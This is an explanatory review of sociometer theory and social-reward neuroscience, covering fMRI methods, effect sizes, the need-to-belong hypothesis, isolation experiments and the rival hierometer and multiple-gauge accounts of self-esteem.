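# Sociometer theory and the neuroscience of social reward

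## Terms and methods needed to read the evidence

Sociometer theory, from social psychology, holds that self-esteem exists to gauge how much other people value a person. It rises when others seem to value the person and falls when they seem not to. Neuroscientists treat praise, smiles and acceptance as rewards, like food and money, and look for the brain activity that goes with them. Both fields start from the fact that people work for approval and that rejection hurts them. Two recurring questions in the research are how the human brain turns another person's approval into reward, and whether anyone knows that computation well enough to copy it, for instance into an artificial agent.

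Suppose Anna gives a talk at work, and afterwards a colleague, Tom, tells her it was the clearest of the day. She goes back to her desk pleased. The experiments only make sense if one distinguishes four things that everyday speech treats as one: Tom's approval, the reward it produces in Anna, the prediction error, and Anna's self-esteem.

The approval is Tom's favourable view of Anna or of her talk. Anna can only infer it from his words, his tone, his face, and what she knows about how freely he praises people. Tom might be flattering her, or he might admire the talk and never mention it. The difference between approval and the signs of it matters in the laboratory, where the "colleague" is often a face or a sentence on a screen. Matyjek, Meliss and colleagues (2020), in *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards*, argue that a smiling face can reward participants only if they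 believe, at least to some extent, that the smile depends on something they did.

Tom's remark rewards Anna if it follows something she did and makes her more likely to do it again. If she volunteers for next month's talk because of what he said, the remark rewarded her. The same remark, made with equally warm approval, might put a colleague who dreads attention off public speaking for good.

The prediction error is the outcome received minus the outcome expected. Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, give the example of someone who expects £10 and gets £16, which makes an error of £6. The same arithmetic applies to compliments. Suppose Anna expected a reaction she would rate 5 out of 10, and Tom's remark was an 8. The error is +3. If she had expected a 9 because Tom praises everyone lavishly, the same remark would give an error of −1, and she might be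 slightly disappointed. A positive error raises the next expectation and a negative one lowers it, in the simplest models by a fixed fraction of the error. When the error is zero, this kind of learning stops.

Self-esteem is how good Anna feels about herself. She could enjoy Tom's compliment and still think no better of herself, perhaps because she suspects that he was only being polite. State self-esteem is how good a person feels about themselves at this moment, and trait self-esteem is their usual level over months or years. Someone with high trait self-esteem can still feel bad about themselves after a botched talk. In *Making Sense of Self-Esteem* (1999), Mark Leary lists success, praise and another person's love among the things that raise self-esteem, so on his account Tom's remark should slightly raise Anna's state self-esteem. It should barely change her trait self-esteem, which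 Leary likens to the resting position of the gauge when no information about acceptance is coming in.

Psychologists mostly measure self-esteem with questionnaires, but they can measure reward by observing what people do. An experiment may therefore show that praise changes people's questionnaire answers without showing that the praise was rewarding.

### Reward in people and in learning machines

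Even specialists use "reward" to mean different things. Diederen and Fletcher combine several ideas when they define rewards as positive or pleasurable outcomes that people are motivated to obtain and will work for. A 2024 review, *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention*, divides reward into pleasure, learning and motivation. These usually occur together but need not. For example, Anna might love hearing the compliment but do nothing to earn another.

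Matyjek and colleagues also distinguish a reward, which *can* strengthen the behaviour that leads to it, from a reinforcer, which does make that behaviour more or less likely. They criticise the field for lacking a clear account of what makes a reward social. A workable definition, based on the behavioural test, is that a social reward is anything another person or animal does or signals that makes the preceding behaviour more likely. Approval and company are examples. This definition also works for mice, which cannot fill in questionnaires, but researchers can tell whether something was a reward only by observing what happens afterwards.

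In machine learning, "reward" has a narrower meaning. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes reinforcement learning as a framework in which an individual learns by trial and error to maximise the total reward it collects. In a computer program the reward is a number, and the program need not feel anything to learn from it. After the program acts, a rule written by the designer (the reward function) returns a number, and the learning procedure adjusts the program so that actions with higher long-run totals become more frequent.

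The designer of such a program can read its reward function, but researchers have to infer the brain's equivalent rule from behaviour and recordings. To copy the human response to approval, an engineer would need to know which inputs count as approval, whose approval counts and for how much, and what reward value results. A finding that a brain region responds to praise indicates where to look for this rule but specifies little of it.

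Rewards also differ in how they get their value. A primary reward is innately rewarding. Diederen and Fletcher give food, drink and sex as examples. Money is a learned reward (also called "secondary" or "conditioned") because people learn to value it for what it buys.

The words of a compliment are plainly learned, since Anna had to learn English before "the clearest of the day" could reward her. But they may be a learned sign of something innately rewarding. Reviewers count a fairly wide range of rewards as innate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* includes touch, grooming and a smile in its table of primary (innate) reinforcers. Matyjek and colleagues also class a smile as primary, but a Facebook thumbs-up as learned. *Cultural Incentive Learning* counts outcomes tied to social motives among the innate rewards.

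Classifying approval as a primary reward does not show that it is one. Approval might have no innate value, and children might come to like it because approving adults feed, comfort and help them. As an adult, Anna would still feel good about Tom's remark and volunteer for the next talk, so adult behaviour alone often can't show which account is right. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the mechanism. If approval is a primary reward, the engineer has to specify in advance something that detects it, but if it is a learned one, a general learning system with a few simpler rewards and a suitable upbringing might come to value approval without a built-in detector.

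### What functional MRI measures

Much of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging, or functional MRI. The participant lies inside a strong magnet and does a task while the scanner takes an image of the brain every second or two. These images track oxygen in the blood rather than the firing of nerve cells.

*Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how neural activity changes the fMRI signal. When neurons become more active, they use more oxygen, and within about two seconds local blood flow increases by more than is needed to supply it. Flow rises by 30 to 50%, while oxygen use rises by only 10 to 15%. The extra blood flushes out haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen. This deoxygenated haemoglobin disturbs the magnetic field and weakens the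 signal, so removing some of it strengthens the signal, typically by 0.6 to 0.8% of the baseline.

The signal is also slow, peaking four to six seconds after the neural activity and taking 12 to 20 seconds to settle. Anna needs perhaps two seconds to hear Tom's remark, compare it with what she expected and feel pleased, so the signals from these steps would overlap in the scanner. Experimenters have to space and vary events carefully to separate the response to an expectation from the response to an outcome.

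Software divides the brain into voxels, cubes a few millimetres across that each contain a great many neurons. The analyst predicts the signal a voxel would show if it responded to the task, fits that prediction to each voxel separately, and then compares conditions, such as praise and a neutral remark. The coloured patches on a published brain map mark the voxels where the difference passed a statistical threshold. Because there are tens of thousands of voxels, some will pass by chance unless the analyst makes the threshold stricter.

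A comparison like this depends on its control condition. Many experiments compare smiling faces with money to isolate what is social about a social reward. Matyjek and colleagues object that smiles and money differ in several other ways. A smile is brief, while money is received after the session and kept. Money is also tangible, and they consider it a learned reward and a smile a primary one. Any of these differences could produce the activation shown on the brain map.

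Researchers dispute how well the blood oxygen signal tracks neural activity. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) estimated oxygen use alongside this signal. They claimed that the two moved in opposite directions in about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change. That figure is uncertain because estimates of oxygen use in single voxels are noisy, and noise alone can flip the sign of a change. In Epp and colleagues' data, oxygen use also rose across the larger areas where the signal rose, but it showed no matching fall in the areas where the signal fell. A reported drop in activity therefore warrants more caution than a reported rise.

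### The brain regions that come up most

The ventral striatum lies deep in the lower front part of each hemisphere. It belongs to the striatum, the largest of the basal ganglia, which are a group of structures beneath the cortex. *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences* describes the ventral (lower) part of the striatum as the smaller one, consisting mainly of the nucleus accumbens. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, reaches it from a small cluster of cells in the midbrain. Diederen and Fletcher identify this route as the main carrier of prediction errors about reward, which is why researchers studying praise often look here first. The scanner records changes in blood oxygen whatever their chemical cause, so a response in the ventral striatum does not by itself show that dopamine was involved.

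The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower, inner part of the frontal lobes, near the midline and above the eye sockets. Matyjek and colleagues cite work in which activity there follows how much a reward is worth to the particular person. *The Interplay of Hippocampus and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Memory-Based Decision Making* explains that it is not a distinct anatomical area. Some researchers outline it by anatomy and others by where the signal changed, for example in response to rewards, so two papers can use the name for somewhat different tissue. Air in the sinuses also distorts the scanner's magnetic field, and Koc and colleagues warn that the signal can drop out in the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with this region. Because of this, a study that detects no activity there is only weak evidence that none occurred.

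The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex matters mostly for the research on rejection and pain. It lies on the inner wall of each hemisphere, above the front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. *Connecting Circuits with Networks in Addiction Neuroscience* traces its connections to emotional, cognitive and motor regions, so many kinds of mental event might raise activity there. According to *Pain Perception and Modulation*, the area labelled dorsal anterior cingulate on earlier maps is part of the midcingulate cortex on newer ones, so an old paper and a recent one may use different names for the same area.

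### Effect size d and meta-analysis

Experiments on self-esteem use different questionnaires with different scales, and a difference of half a point on one scale says little about half a point on another. The standardised effect size d gets round this by dividing the difference by the spread of the scores:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how far individual scores typically lie from their group's average. Suppose people accepted by a group average 5.5 on a self-esteem scale, people rejected by it average 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1. Then d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the accepted people score above the average rejected person, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A d of 0.2 gives 58%, and a d of 0.8 gives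 79%. Psychologists often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following a rule of thumb from the statistician Jacob Cohen, but the groups still overlap substantially even when the effect is "large".

Because d is divided by the standard deviation, it depends on how varied the participants are. If an experimenter recruits people who are all much alike, the standard deviation shrinks and d grows, even if the rejection hurts no more than it would in a more varied group. d also doesn't measure how certain the result is. A d of 0.8 from two thousand people deserves much more confidence than the same d from twenty.

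Meta-analysis statistically pools results from many studies of the same question, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If one experiment with 20 people per group finds d = 0.8 and another with 200 per group finds d = 0.2, their plain average is 0.5. Weighting by precision gives about 0.25, because the larger study counts for more than ten times as much. If the analyst has reason to think the true effect differs between studies, for example because they involve different ages or kinds of rejection, a common alternative spreads the weights more evenly and also estimates how much the effects vary.

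Pooling studies in a meta-analysis reduces the effect of chance on the estimate, but it does not correct errors that all the studies share, and it cannot include unpublished experiments. If researchers leave most of their null results unpublished, the estimate will be precise but too high.

Brain imaging needs its own form of meta-analysis because many imaging papers report only the coordinates where the response peaked, not an effect size for each voxel. The analyst collects these coordinates and tests whether they cluster more tightly than expected by chance. This gives a location but no effect size (d). In the usual form of the method, a study that found no response in a region contributes no peak, so it doesn't count as evidence against a response there.

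## The need to belong as a basic motive

If approval is innately rewarding, that may be part of a broader innate desire to connect with other people. Baumeister and Leary (1995) made the best-known case for such a desire in *The Need to Belong*, a review of decades of existing research. They hypothesized that humans have a drive to form and keep at least a minimum number of lasting, positive relationships.

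The need to belong has two parts. A person needs frequent contact with a few others, ideally pleasant and at least mostly free of conflict, and this contact has to happen within a lasting bond of concern for each other's welfare. Chatting to a different stranger on the train every morning would not satisfy the need, nor would having a devoted brother abroad whom one never speaks to. Baumeister and Leary were less sure that the concern has to be mutual. They thought a person's belief that someone else cares about them and will continue to might be decisive.

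Baumeister and Leary set nine criteria for calling a motive fundamental. It should operate in almost any circumstances, affect emotion, direct thought, cause harm when it goes unmet, and produce goal-directed behaviour that eases off once the motive is satisfied. It should also be universal, not derive from some other motive, influence many kinds of behaviour, and help to explain patterns in history, economics or sociology. They also described evidence that would count against their claim that the need to belong is fundamental, such as many people living happy, healthy lives in isolation.

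### Forming bonds and resisting their loss

If the motive operates in almost any circumstances, people should form bonds without much encouragement. In the Robbers Cave study, published in 1961, experimenters randomly assigned boys who had never met to two groups, and strong loyalties developed quickly within each. When the experimenters later merged the groups, which had become bitter rivals, and gave them shared goals, the boys mostly adapted. Baumeister and Leary also cite experiments in which people gave larger rewards to members of their own group even though a lottery had decided membership. This is weaker evidence, since people can favour their own group without wanting to see any of its members again.

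Baumeister and Leary give special weight to bonds that form in bad conditions, because simple association should make people dislike whoever was with them when they suffered. Forty years after the Second World War, the veterans with the strongest ties were those who had been through heavy combat together and lost comrades. But comrades also protect each other, so soldiers could have learned to associate them with relief from fear. Baumeister and Leary acknowledge that the comfort of having others nearby may come from years of experience with supportive people.

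People also resist losing bonds. Members of encounter groups know from the start when the meetings will end, yet they plan reunions, most of which never take place. Most people who get a Christmas card from a stranger send one back, though this may just be politeness. Divorce usually hurts even those who wanted it. The evidence on divorce is observational because researchers cannot ethically assign couples to divorce. Some former spouses stay in contact, but practical ties such as shared children explain part of this.

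The evidence on thought is more experimental. When people take turns reading words aloud, they remember their own words well but remember the words just before and after their turn poorly. One experimenter found the same pattern for the words read by a participant's dating partner and the words around them. On emotion, much of the evidence concerns loneliness. Lonely people spend about as much time with others as people who are not lonely, but less of it with friends and family, which suggests that a lack of contact alone doesn't explain their loneliness. One study found a correlation of −0.71 between loneliness and feeling included and accepted. That is very strong for psychology, but the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing.

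Baumeister and Leary hypothesized that people need both contact and a bond. Couples who lived apart for work valued their marriages but missed small talk, which telephone calls did not fully replace. Wives of submariners suffered anxiety, depression and illness during their husbands' absences. Baumeister and Leary admit that they found no rigorous evidence on contact without a bond. They relied on impressionistic studies of prostitutes, many of whom preferred repeat customers to a quicker and more lucrative turnover.

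### Isolation, illness and death

Baumeister and Leary call something a need, rather than a want, only if going without it causes harm beyond temporary distress. They cite a 1979 summary of American data in which divorced, single and widowed people had higher death rates than married people for all causes of death. In a 1987 study, married cancer patients survived better than single ones after the researchers allowed for smoking, timing of diagnosis and likelihood of treatment. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The relentless pursuit of acceptance and belonging*, add that chronic loneliness predicts high blood pressure and increased mortality.

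These findings come from different measures. The marriage statistics classify a single man with six close friends as deprived, but not a wife whose husband ignores her. This matters because bad marriages seem to provide little of the benefit. One study found poorer immune function in both unhappily married and separated women.

Causation could also run the other way, since illness makes it harder to find a partner or keep up friendships. Baumeister and Leary reply that the raised risks of divorced people shrink or disappear when they remarry. But this could be because healthier people are more likely to remarry. Baumeister and Leary also say that the studies able to test the direction of causation consistently pointed to belonging as the cause.

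Even a proven effect on mortality would establish only part of the hypothesis. People can need something for their health without being motivated to seek it, as when someone short of vitamin D does not crave it. Showing that belonging is a motive requires evidence that people want it more when they lack it and less when they have had enough.

### Satiation and substitution

Hunger subsides after a meal, and within limits one food can replace another. If the need to belong works similarly, people with enough relationships should be less eager for new ones (satiation), and a new relationship should make up for a lost one (substitution).

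Although students are surrounded by potential friends, they have the vast majority of their meaningful interactions with the same six people. Happiness was associated with the amount and quality of social contact among elderly women without children, but not among those with children, perhaps because occasional visits already gave them the minimum contact they needed. Women in prison form make-believe families, with fellow inmates as parents, husbands and children. But people do not treat all relationships as interchangeable, and good friendships do not offset the harm of a bad marriage.

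The most direct experiments concern praise. In 1958 Gewirtz and Baer showed that approving remarks improved children's performance on a task, and did so more if the children had first spent a short time alone. Praise no longer helped if an interviewer had already praised and admired whatever the children said about themselves. Later studies replicated these results and found that children's response to non-social rewards did not change. However, it is hard to tell whether the children wanted approval or company, because isolation deprived them of both and the interview supplied both.

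Baumeister and Leary concluded that the evidence did not yet strongly support either satiation or substitution. People who fall in love see less of their old friends, for example, but this could be because they have less time. Leary and Gabriel ask whether belonging is one motive or several. Evolutionary psychologists have proposed at least five, for communities, working groups, mates, kin and friends, because each accepts and rejects people on different grounds. Leary and Gabriel answer that there may also be a general motive, since rejection feels much the same in all five and one kind of relationship can partly replace another, but they say the question still needs careful research.

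### A day alone compared with a day without food

Tomova and six colleagues (2020) compared social isolation with hunger directly. They recruited 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 40, including 27 women. Most were students, all had plenty of social contact, and none lived alone. Each participant spent ten hours alone in a room with puzzles and a stocked fridge, but no phone, email or fiction. On another day they fasted for ten hours, and a third day served as a baseline. The order varied between participants.

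At the end of each of these days, participants looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and, as a control, flowers while in the scanner. The team had registered in advance its predictions about the substantia nigra and ventral tegmental area, neighbouring parts of the midbrain that are rich in dopamine cells. *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation* had already linked other midbrain dopamine cells to a loneliness-like state in mice.

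Of the 40 participants, 36 felt lonelier after isolation. Craving for company averaged 66 on a 100-point scale, compared with 80 for food after fasting. When Tomova's team defined the midbrain region by anatomy, it responded more to food pictures after fasting than after isolation, but its response to social pictures did not differ significantly between the two days (p = 0.50, so a gap at least that large would arise by chance half the time if isolation and fasting had the same effect). The team also defined a region by function, using the midbrain voxels that responded most to reward and novelty in a separate task. This region responded more to social pictures after isolation than after fasting (p = 0.01). The paper's main claim, that isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger, therefore depends a good deal on how researchers define the region.

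The baseline day complicates the claim further. If isolation creates a hunger for company, social pictures should produce a stronger response after isolation than on an ordinary day, but the increase was small and not statistically significant. The clearest change from baseline was a weaker response to food after isolation. Tomova's team suggests that deprivation focuses motivation on whatever is missing instead of increasing it. Another possible explanation is that participants had a full fridge beside them during the ten hours of isolation, so they may have been less hungry.

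The team also trained a computer program to distinguish food from flowers by the pattern of midbrain activity after fasting, then tested it on social pictures and flowers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 54.2% of the time after isolation and 53.4% at baseline, which was not a significant difference. In a more direct comparison, the pattern for social pictures after isolation was closer to the pattern for food after fasting than to the pattern for food at baseline (p = 0.025). This is better evidence for a shared craving signal, though it comes from one small sample.

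Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, ran a similar comparison without a scanner. Thirty women spent eight hours without social contact, eight hours without food, and eight hours with meals and half-hour calls to friends and family. Isolation raised the desire for contact by about 14 points out of 100, while food deprivation raised the desire for food by about 35. Tiredness and lack of energy changed by similar amounts during isolation and food deprivation. In a separate field study of 87 adults during a COVID-19 lockdown, energy fell after a day without contact only among those who lived alone or described themselves as very sociable.

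A short time alone makes well-connected people want company, though less intensely than a short fast makes them want food. The comparison with hunger may not hold over longer periods. The participants in Tomova's study who were lonelier to begin with craved contact less after isolation and had a weaker midbrain response to social pictures. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* treats this as a sign that the brain changes when acute isolation becomes chronic loneliness, but the data are correlational and don't justify that conclusion.

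The participants differed in loneliness before the experiment began, although the team had excluded anyone who scored as clearly lonely. The lonelier participants also responded less to food at baseline, so a generally weak response to rewards may have come before their loneliness.

### Could people learn the motive?

The company of others, like approval, could be a learned reward. A learned desire for it would still meet most of Baumeister and Leary's criteria for a basic motive, as the desire for money does. People pursue money in most settings, think and worry about it often, suffer when they lack it and organise much of their behaviour around it. The desire for money also helps to explain economic history.

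A liking for people could be universal even if it is learned, because every surviving infant has had someone to feed it. Money is different, since some societies have had none. Baumeister and Leary note that infants form attachments long before they can calculate benefits, but learning by association requires no calculation and can start with the first feed.

Brain responses don't settle whether the need to belong is innate. Tomova's team chose its midbrain region partly because cravings for addictive drugs, which people acquire, activate it. Baumeister and Leary cite early evidence that the brain's opioid system takes part in social bonding, but they say it isn't enough to prove that the need is innate.

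Baumeister and Leary only tentatively assume that the need to belong meets the remaining criterion, that the motive should not derive from another one. Leary and Gabriel later distinguished the evolved need from tactical efforts to belong, such as joining a business association to find customers. This distinction rules out some false examples, but someone who has learned to enjoy company for its own sake isn't being tactical, and would look just like someone born with the need.

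### Company, bonds and approval

Anna can have company, a bond or approval without the other two. She has company in a busy café full of strangers. She has a bond with her brother abroad, even in months when they don't speak. A stranger who writes to praise her talk gives her approval, while a close friend may find the same talk dull without the friendship ending.

The evidence for wanting company is the most direct, because experimenters took company away and the desire for it rose. Participants kept their relationships with friends and family throughout, so the experiments did not test the loss of a bond. Neither team compared an hour with a friend to an hour with a pleasant stranger, which would help show whether people missed company in general or particular people.

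The evidence on bonds is broader but mostly correlational. The findings on loneliness and unhappy marriages both suggest that contact alone is not enough. The experiments with children show that approval can work as a reward and that its effect can wear off, but they do not show that children's liking for approval is innate.

Baumeister and Leary treat approval largely as a prerequisite for forming bonds. Leary and Gabriel link approval to bonds through relational value, which is how much another person values having a relationship with you. According to sociometer theory, self-esteem tracks relational value. For example, Tom might admire Anna's talk but hardly notice if she left the company. If people want approval only as a sign of relational value, his praise should please Anna less once she realises he would hardly notice her leaving, whereas if approval is rewarding in itself, his praise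 should still please her.

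## Sociometer theory and its rivals

In sociometer theory, self-esteem is part of a control system, like the fuel gauge in a car. Mark Leary and three colleagues made this comparison in 1995, in one of the papers that introduced the theory, and Glenn (1998) retells it in *An Evolutionary-Psychological Interpretation of Self-Esteem*. An alien notices that human drivers return the needle to "full" whenever it nears "empty", and concludes that people like full gauges. Leary's group thought psychologists had made the same mistake when they saw people protect their self-esteem and assumed that people simply wanted it, without asking what it measures.

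### From a cue to a repair

Suppose Tom usually has lunch with Anna but goes without her three days in a row. This is a cue that he may value her company less than he did. Leary thinks people monitor such cues continuously and are especially sensitive to a drop in how much others value them. Tom's behavior should therefore bother Anna more than that of a colleague who has always ignored her.

The cue lowers Anna's estimate of her relational value to Tom. She feels this as a drop in state self-esteem, and the unpleasant feeling draws her attention to the problem. She tries to repair the relationship, perhaps by asking Tom whether she has upset him or by offering to help with his report. If he is glad of her company, her estimate recovers, she feels better about herself and she stops trying. A thermostat works in a similar way, turning the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it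 is warm enough. In the original theory, the target is a minimum level of acceptance, so someone with plenty of good relationships has little to repair.

Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues (2016), in *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*, distinguish the system's "indicative" function, which is to track acceptance, from its "imperative" function, which is to prompt behaviour that restores it. They consider the evidence good for the first function but mixed for the second. In some experiments excluded people become keener to make friends, but in others they become more hostile and less willing to help.

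Leary does not quantify any of this. He does not say how low the reading must fall before a person acts, or how the opinions of ten colleagues and one brother combine into a single reading. His description is detailed enough to draw a diagram of the loop, but it does not specify how most of the parts work.

### Do people want acceptance or self-esteem?

Leary argues that people who seem to be pursuing self-esteem are really trying to avoid rejection. He points out that events other people know about affect self-esteem much more than events only the person knows about. If self-esteem were a purely private judgement, Anna would feel just as bad about botching her talk in an empty room as in front of her colleagues.

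Sociometer theory attributes both low self-esteem and problems such as depression and loneliness to a history of rejection, and holds that low self-esteem does not cause the problems. Programmes that raise self-esteem do help participants, but they also teach them social skills or improve their appearance, which could lead others to value them more.

Contrary to sociometer theory, many psychologists have assumed that people have a universal and fundamental need for self-esteem (Crocker and Park, 2004). Crocker and Park cite a finding that the best predictor of how satisfying people find a positive event is its effect on their self-esteem. They also list Leary among those who think humans evolved to pursue self-esteem, although he argues nearly the reverse.

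Why a feeling evolved is a separate question from what a person wants. A taste for sweetness may have evolved because sweet foods contain energy, but people still enjoy diet drinks. Self-esteem could likewise have evolved to track acceptance, while people now seek the good feeling for its own sake. Leary's evidence about public and private events shows what raises or lowers self-esteem, but not whether people seek acceptance or the feeling itself. To test that, a researcher would have to offer people one without the other, for example a way to feel better about themselves that didn't change anyone else's opinion of them.

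In terror management theory, self-esteem has a quite different purpose. Sheldon Solomon, Jeff Greenberg and Tom Pyszczynski proposed that it protects people from the fear that comes with knowing they will die. Their best evidence comes from experiments. By Glenn's account, people reminded of their own death tried to bolster their self-esteem, and people whose self-esteem had been raised beforehand did not become more anxious when they encountered material about death.

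Glenn reports two objections. Roy Baumeister argued that people face imminent death too rarely for it to explain all concern with self-esteem. Leary's group argued that fear of death is useful, so evolution should not have favoured something that dampens it. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because paralysing fear is not useful. A better objection is that the experiments do not show that self-esteem exists specifically to calm the fear of death. People who feel valued may be calmer about most threats because they can expect help.

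### From inclusion to relational value

In the 1995 version of the theory, the gauge tracks social inclusion, or how far other people accept or exclude someone. Leary's group supported this with five studies, two of them experiments on exclusion. In the first study, participants rated how other people would react to 16 actions, such as donating blood, losing their temper or cheating in an exam. Later they rated how they would feel about themselves after each one. The two sets of ratings were highly correlated. In another study, participants wrote about a real social occasion, and those who had felt more excluded remembered feeling worse about themselves. In the last study, people who generally felt included had higher trait self-esteem.

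But some of the 16 events had little to do with inclusion. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018), in *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?*, cite dropping out of college, getting a poor evaluation from a boss and joining an honour society. These events affect how much others respect a person at least as much as whether others accept that person.

*The Nature and Function of Self-Esteem* (Leary and Baumeister, 2000) sets out the revised version, in which the gauge tracks relational value, meaning how much other people value their relationship with a person. People can value a relationship with Anna because she is kind or funny, or because she wins contracts. Leary later wrote that failure, embarrassment and being outperformed all lower self-esteem because they could lower a person's relational value.

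The 2000 version explains more than the 1995 version, but it is harder to test. Suppose Anna wins her company's sales prize. Her colleagues respect her more but like her no better, and her self-esteem rises. The 1995 version doesn't explain the rise, since nobody has become more accepting of her. A defender of the 2000 version can say that the prize raised her relational value, but could also have said that the prize didn't raise it if her self-esteem had stayed the same. The 2000 version fits both outcomes unless someone measures relational value separately from self-esteem.

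Mahadevan and her co-authors call the revised version vague about which relational variable self-esteem tracks. That seems a little harsh, because relational value has a definition and a researcher could ask Anna's colleagues how much they would mind if she left. The revised theory then makes the risky prediction that admiration from someone who would hardly miss Anna should do little for her self-esteem. The main surveys compared being liked with being admired, because admiration matters in its own right under a rival theory. They did not ask how much the admirers would miss the person they admired.

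### A gauge of status

*Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* introduced hierometer theory, a rival to sociometer theory. Its central claim is that self-esteem tracks social status, meaning how much others respect and admire a person. Status differs from inclusion, which means being liked and accepted. For example, people can respect a competitor they dislike, or be fond of a friend whose judgement they don't respect.

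The case for a status gauge starts from the fact that almost all human societies have hierarchies. People of higher status tend to be healthier, have more choice of partners and have more children. But status is relative, so one person can rise only if someone else falls, and people who compete for it can lose badly. People therefore need some way to judge when to compete.

Mahadevan's team compares this to poker, where a good player raises with a strong hand and folds with a weak one. Similarly, past respect is a sign of skills or resources that would help a person win again. Someone with high self-esteem should be assertive, and someone with low self-esteem should give way. If Anna's colleagues have admired her last five talks, she might argue for her plan in a meeting. After five poor talks, she might do better to keep quiet.

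In sociometer theory, low self-esteem prompts behaviour that should raise it again, whereas in hierometer theory it prompts behaviour suited to a low position, which may keep the person there. An older theory, from the anthropologist Jerome Barkow, also tied self-esteem to social standing. Mahadevan reads it as implying that people who lose standing should become more assertive to win it back.

Some older experiments suggest that standing affects self-esteem even when no one has accepted or rejected the participant. Job candidates felt better about themselves after meeting a shabbily dressed rival than after meeting a smartly dressed one. Participants assigned to be supervisors rated themselves more highly than those assigned to be subordinates. A defender of relational value could answer that a candidate who looks better than a rival also has reason to expect the employer to want them.

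### Several gauges instead of one

Kirkpatrick and Ellis (2007), in *An Evolutionary-Psychological Approach to Self-esteem*, propose that people have several gauges, each for a different kind of relationship. Hill and Buss (2008), in *The Evolution of Self-Esteem*, name mating, coalitions and prestige hierarchies as examples.

The argument is that a single reading would often lead a person to try to fix the wrong problem. If a man Anna is dating loses interest in her, being more helpful at work will not solve the problem. People also look for different qualities in different relationships. Hill and Buss note that willingness to risk one's life makes someone a more valuable ally in war but perhaps a less valuable parent. If one value rose while the other fell, a combined reading could stay the same, and the person would not notice either change.

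Glenn, whose thesis Kirkpatrick supervised, expected the gauge that tracks a person's value as a mate to matter most, because mating affects reproduction so directly. He found that the effect of exclusion on self-esteem depended partly on who did the excluding. This result is consistent with several gauges, but also with a single gauge that weights some people's opinions more than others'.

Better evidence comes from Kirkpatrick, Waugh and colleagues (2002), in *The functional domain-specificity of self-esteem and the differential prediction of aggression*. In two experiments, participants could act aggressively towards someone who had evaluated their essay. In the first, people who thought themselves superior to others were more aggressive, and people who felt socially included were less so. In the second, which simulated competition for a mate, only people's view of their own value as a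 mate predicted aggression. General self-esteem did not help predict aggression in either experiment.

Averaging several self-evaluations would have hidden these patterns, because two of them ran in opposite directions. This is a good reason to measure each self-evaluation separately, but it does not show that a separate mechanism evolved for each. People could learn that being attractive and being included matter in different situations.

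Self-esteem in different areas of life tends to rise and fall together. Hill and Buss think this is compatible with several gauges because some qualities matter in almost every relationship. Good health, for example, makes someone more valuable as a partner, an ally and a relative, so falling ill should lower several readings at once. They also think fully separate systems for judging such qualities would be wasteful. Researchers could test their view by checking whether a change that affects someone's value in only one kind of relationship moves only the matching gauge. But Hill and Buss do not specify how many gauges there are, so a researcher who found no effect in one area could always divide the areas differently.

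Hill and Buss also propose more components than the simple loop has. In their account, a person stores a picture of their own qualities, monitors how they compare with others and updates the picture. They then evaluate the result, feel motivated by it and choose what to do. Trait self-esteem is how the person feels about the stored picture, and state self-esteem is how they feel about the latest change to it.

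### Surveys of status and inclusion

Mahadevan and her colleagues tested sociometer and hierometer theory side by side in four online surveys. Participants rated their agreement with statements about how other people usually see them. Some statements were about status (being admired or important), and others were about inclusion (being liked or accepted). Participants also filled in a self-esteem questionnaire, in most cases the Rosenberg scale, which has ten items such as "I feel that I have a number of good qualities".

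The 2016 surveys covered 626 and 680 adults, most of them in the United States. The first 2018 survey had 940 participants from more than 60 countries. The second had 627 American participants, and the team registered its predictions and analysis in advance. The table gives partial correlations, which measure how strongly self-esteem correlates with status among people with the same inclusion score, or with inclusion among people with the same status score. The 2016 figures are also adjusted for narcissism.

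| Survey | Participants | Status and self-esteem | Inclusion and self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*, first | 626 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders*, second | 680 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Mahadevan and colleagues (2018), first | 940 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Mahadevan and colleagues (2018), second | 627 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Self-esteem correlated with both status and inclusion in every survey, and to a similar degree. A theory in which self-esteem tracks only one of them leaves out half of this pattern. The revised sociometer theory can accommodate both correlations, since people may value someone they admire or someone they like, but it did not predict the correlations' relative size.

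The narcissism results suggest that people can tell being admired from being liked. Among the 940 participants, narcissism had a partial correlation of 0.31 with status but only 0.01 with inclusion. In the survey of 627, the figures were 0.40 and −0.22. If participants had ticked every favourable statement about themselves, narcissism should have correlated positively with both.

When the team checked which statements belonged together in the survey of 940 people, three fitted neither the status group nor the inclusion group, so the team dropped them. All three were about approval, such as whether other people approve of the participant's behaviour. The surveys therefore show that self-esteem goes with being liked and being admired, but not whether approval of what a person does has an effect of its own.

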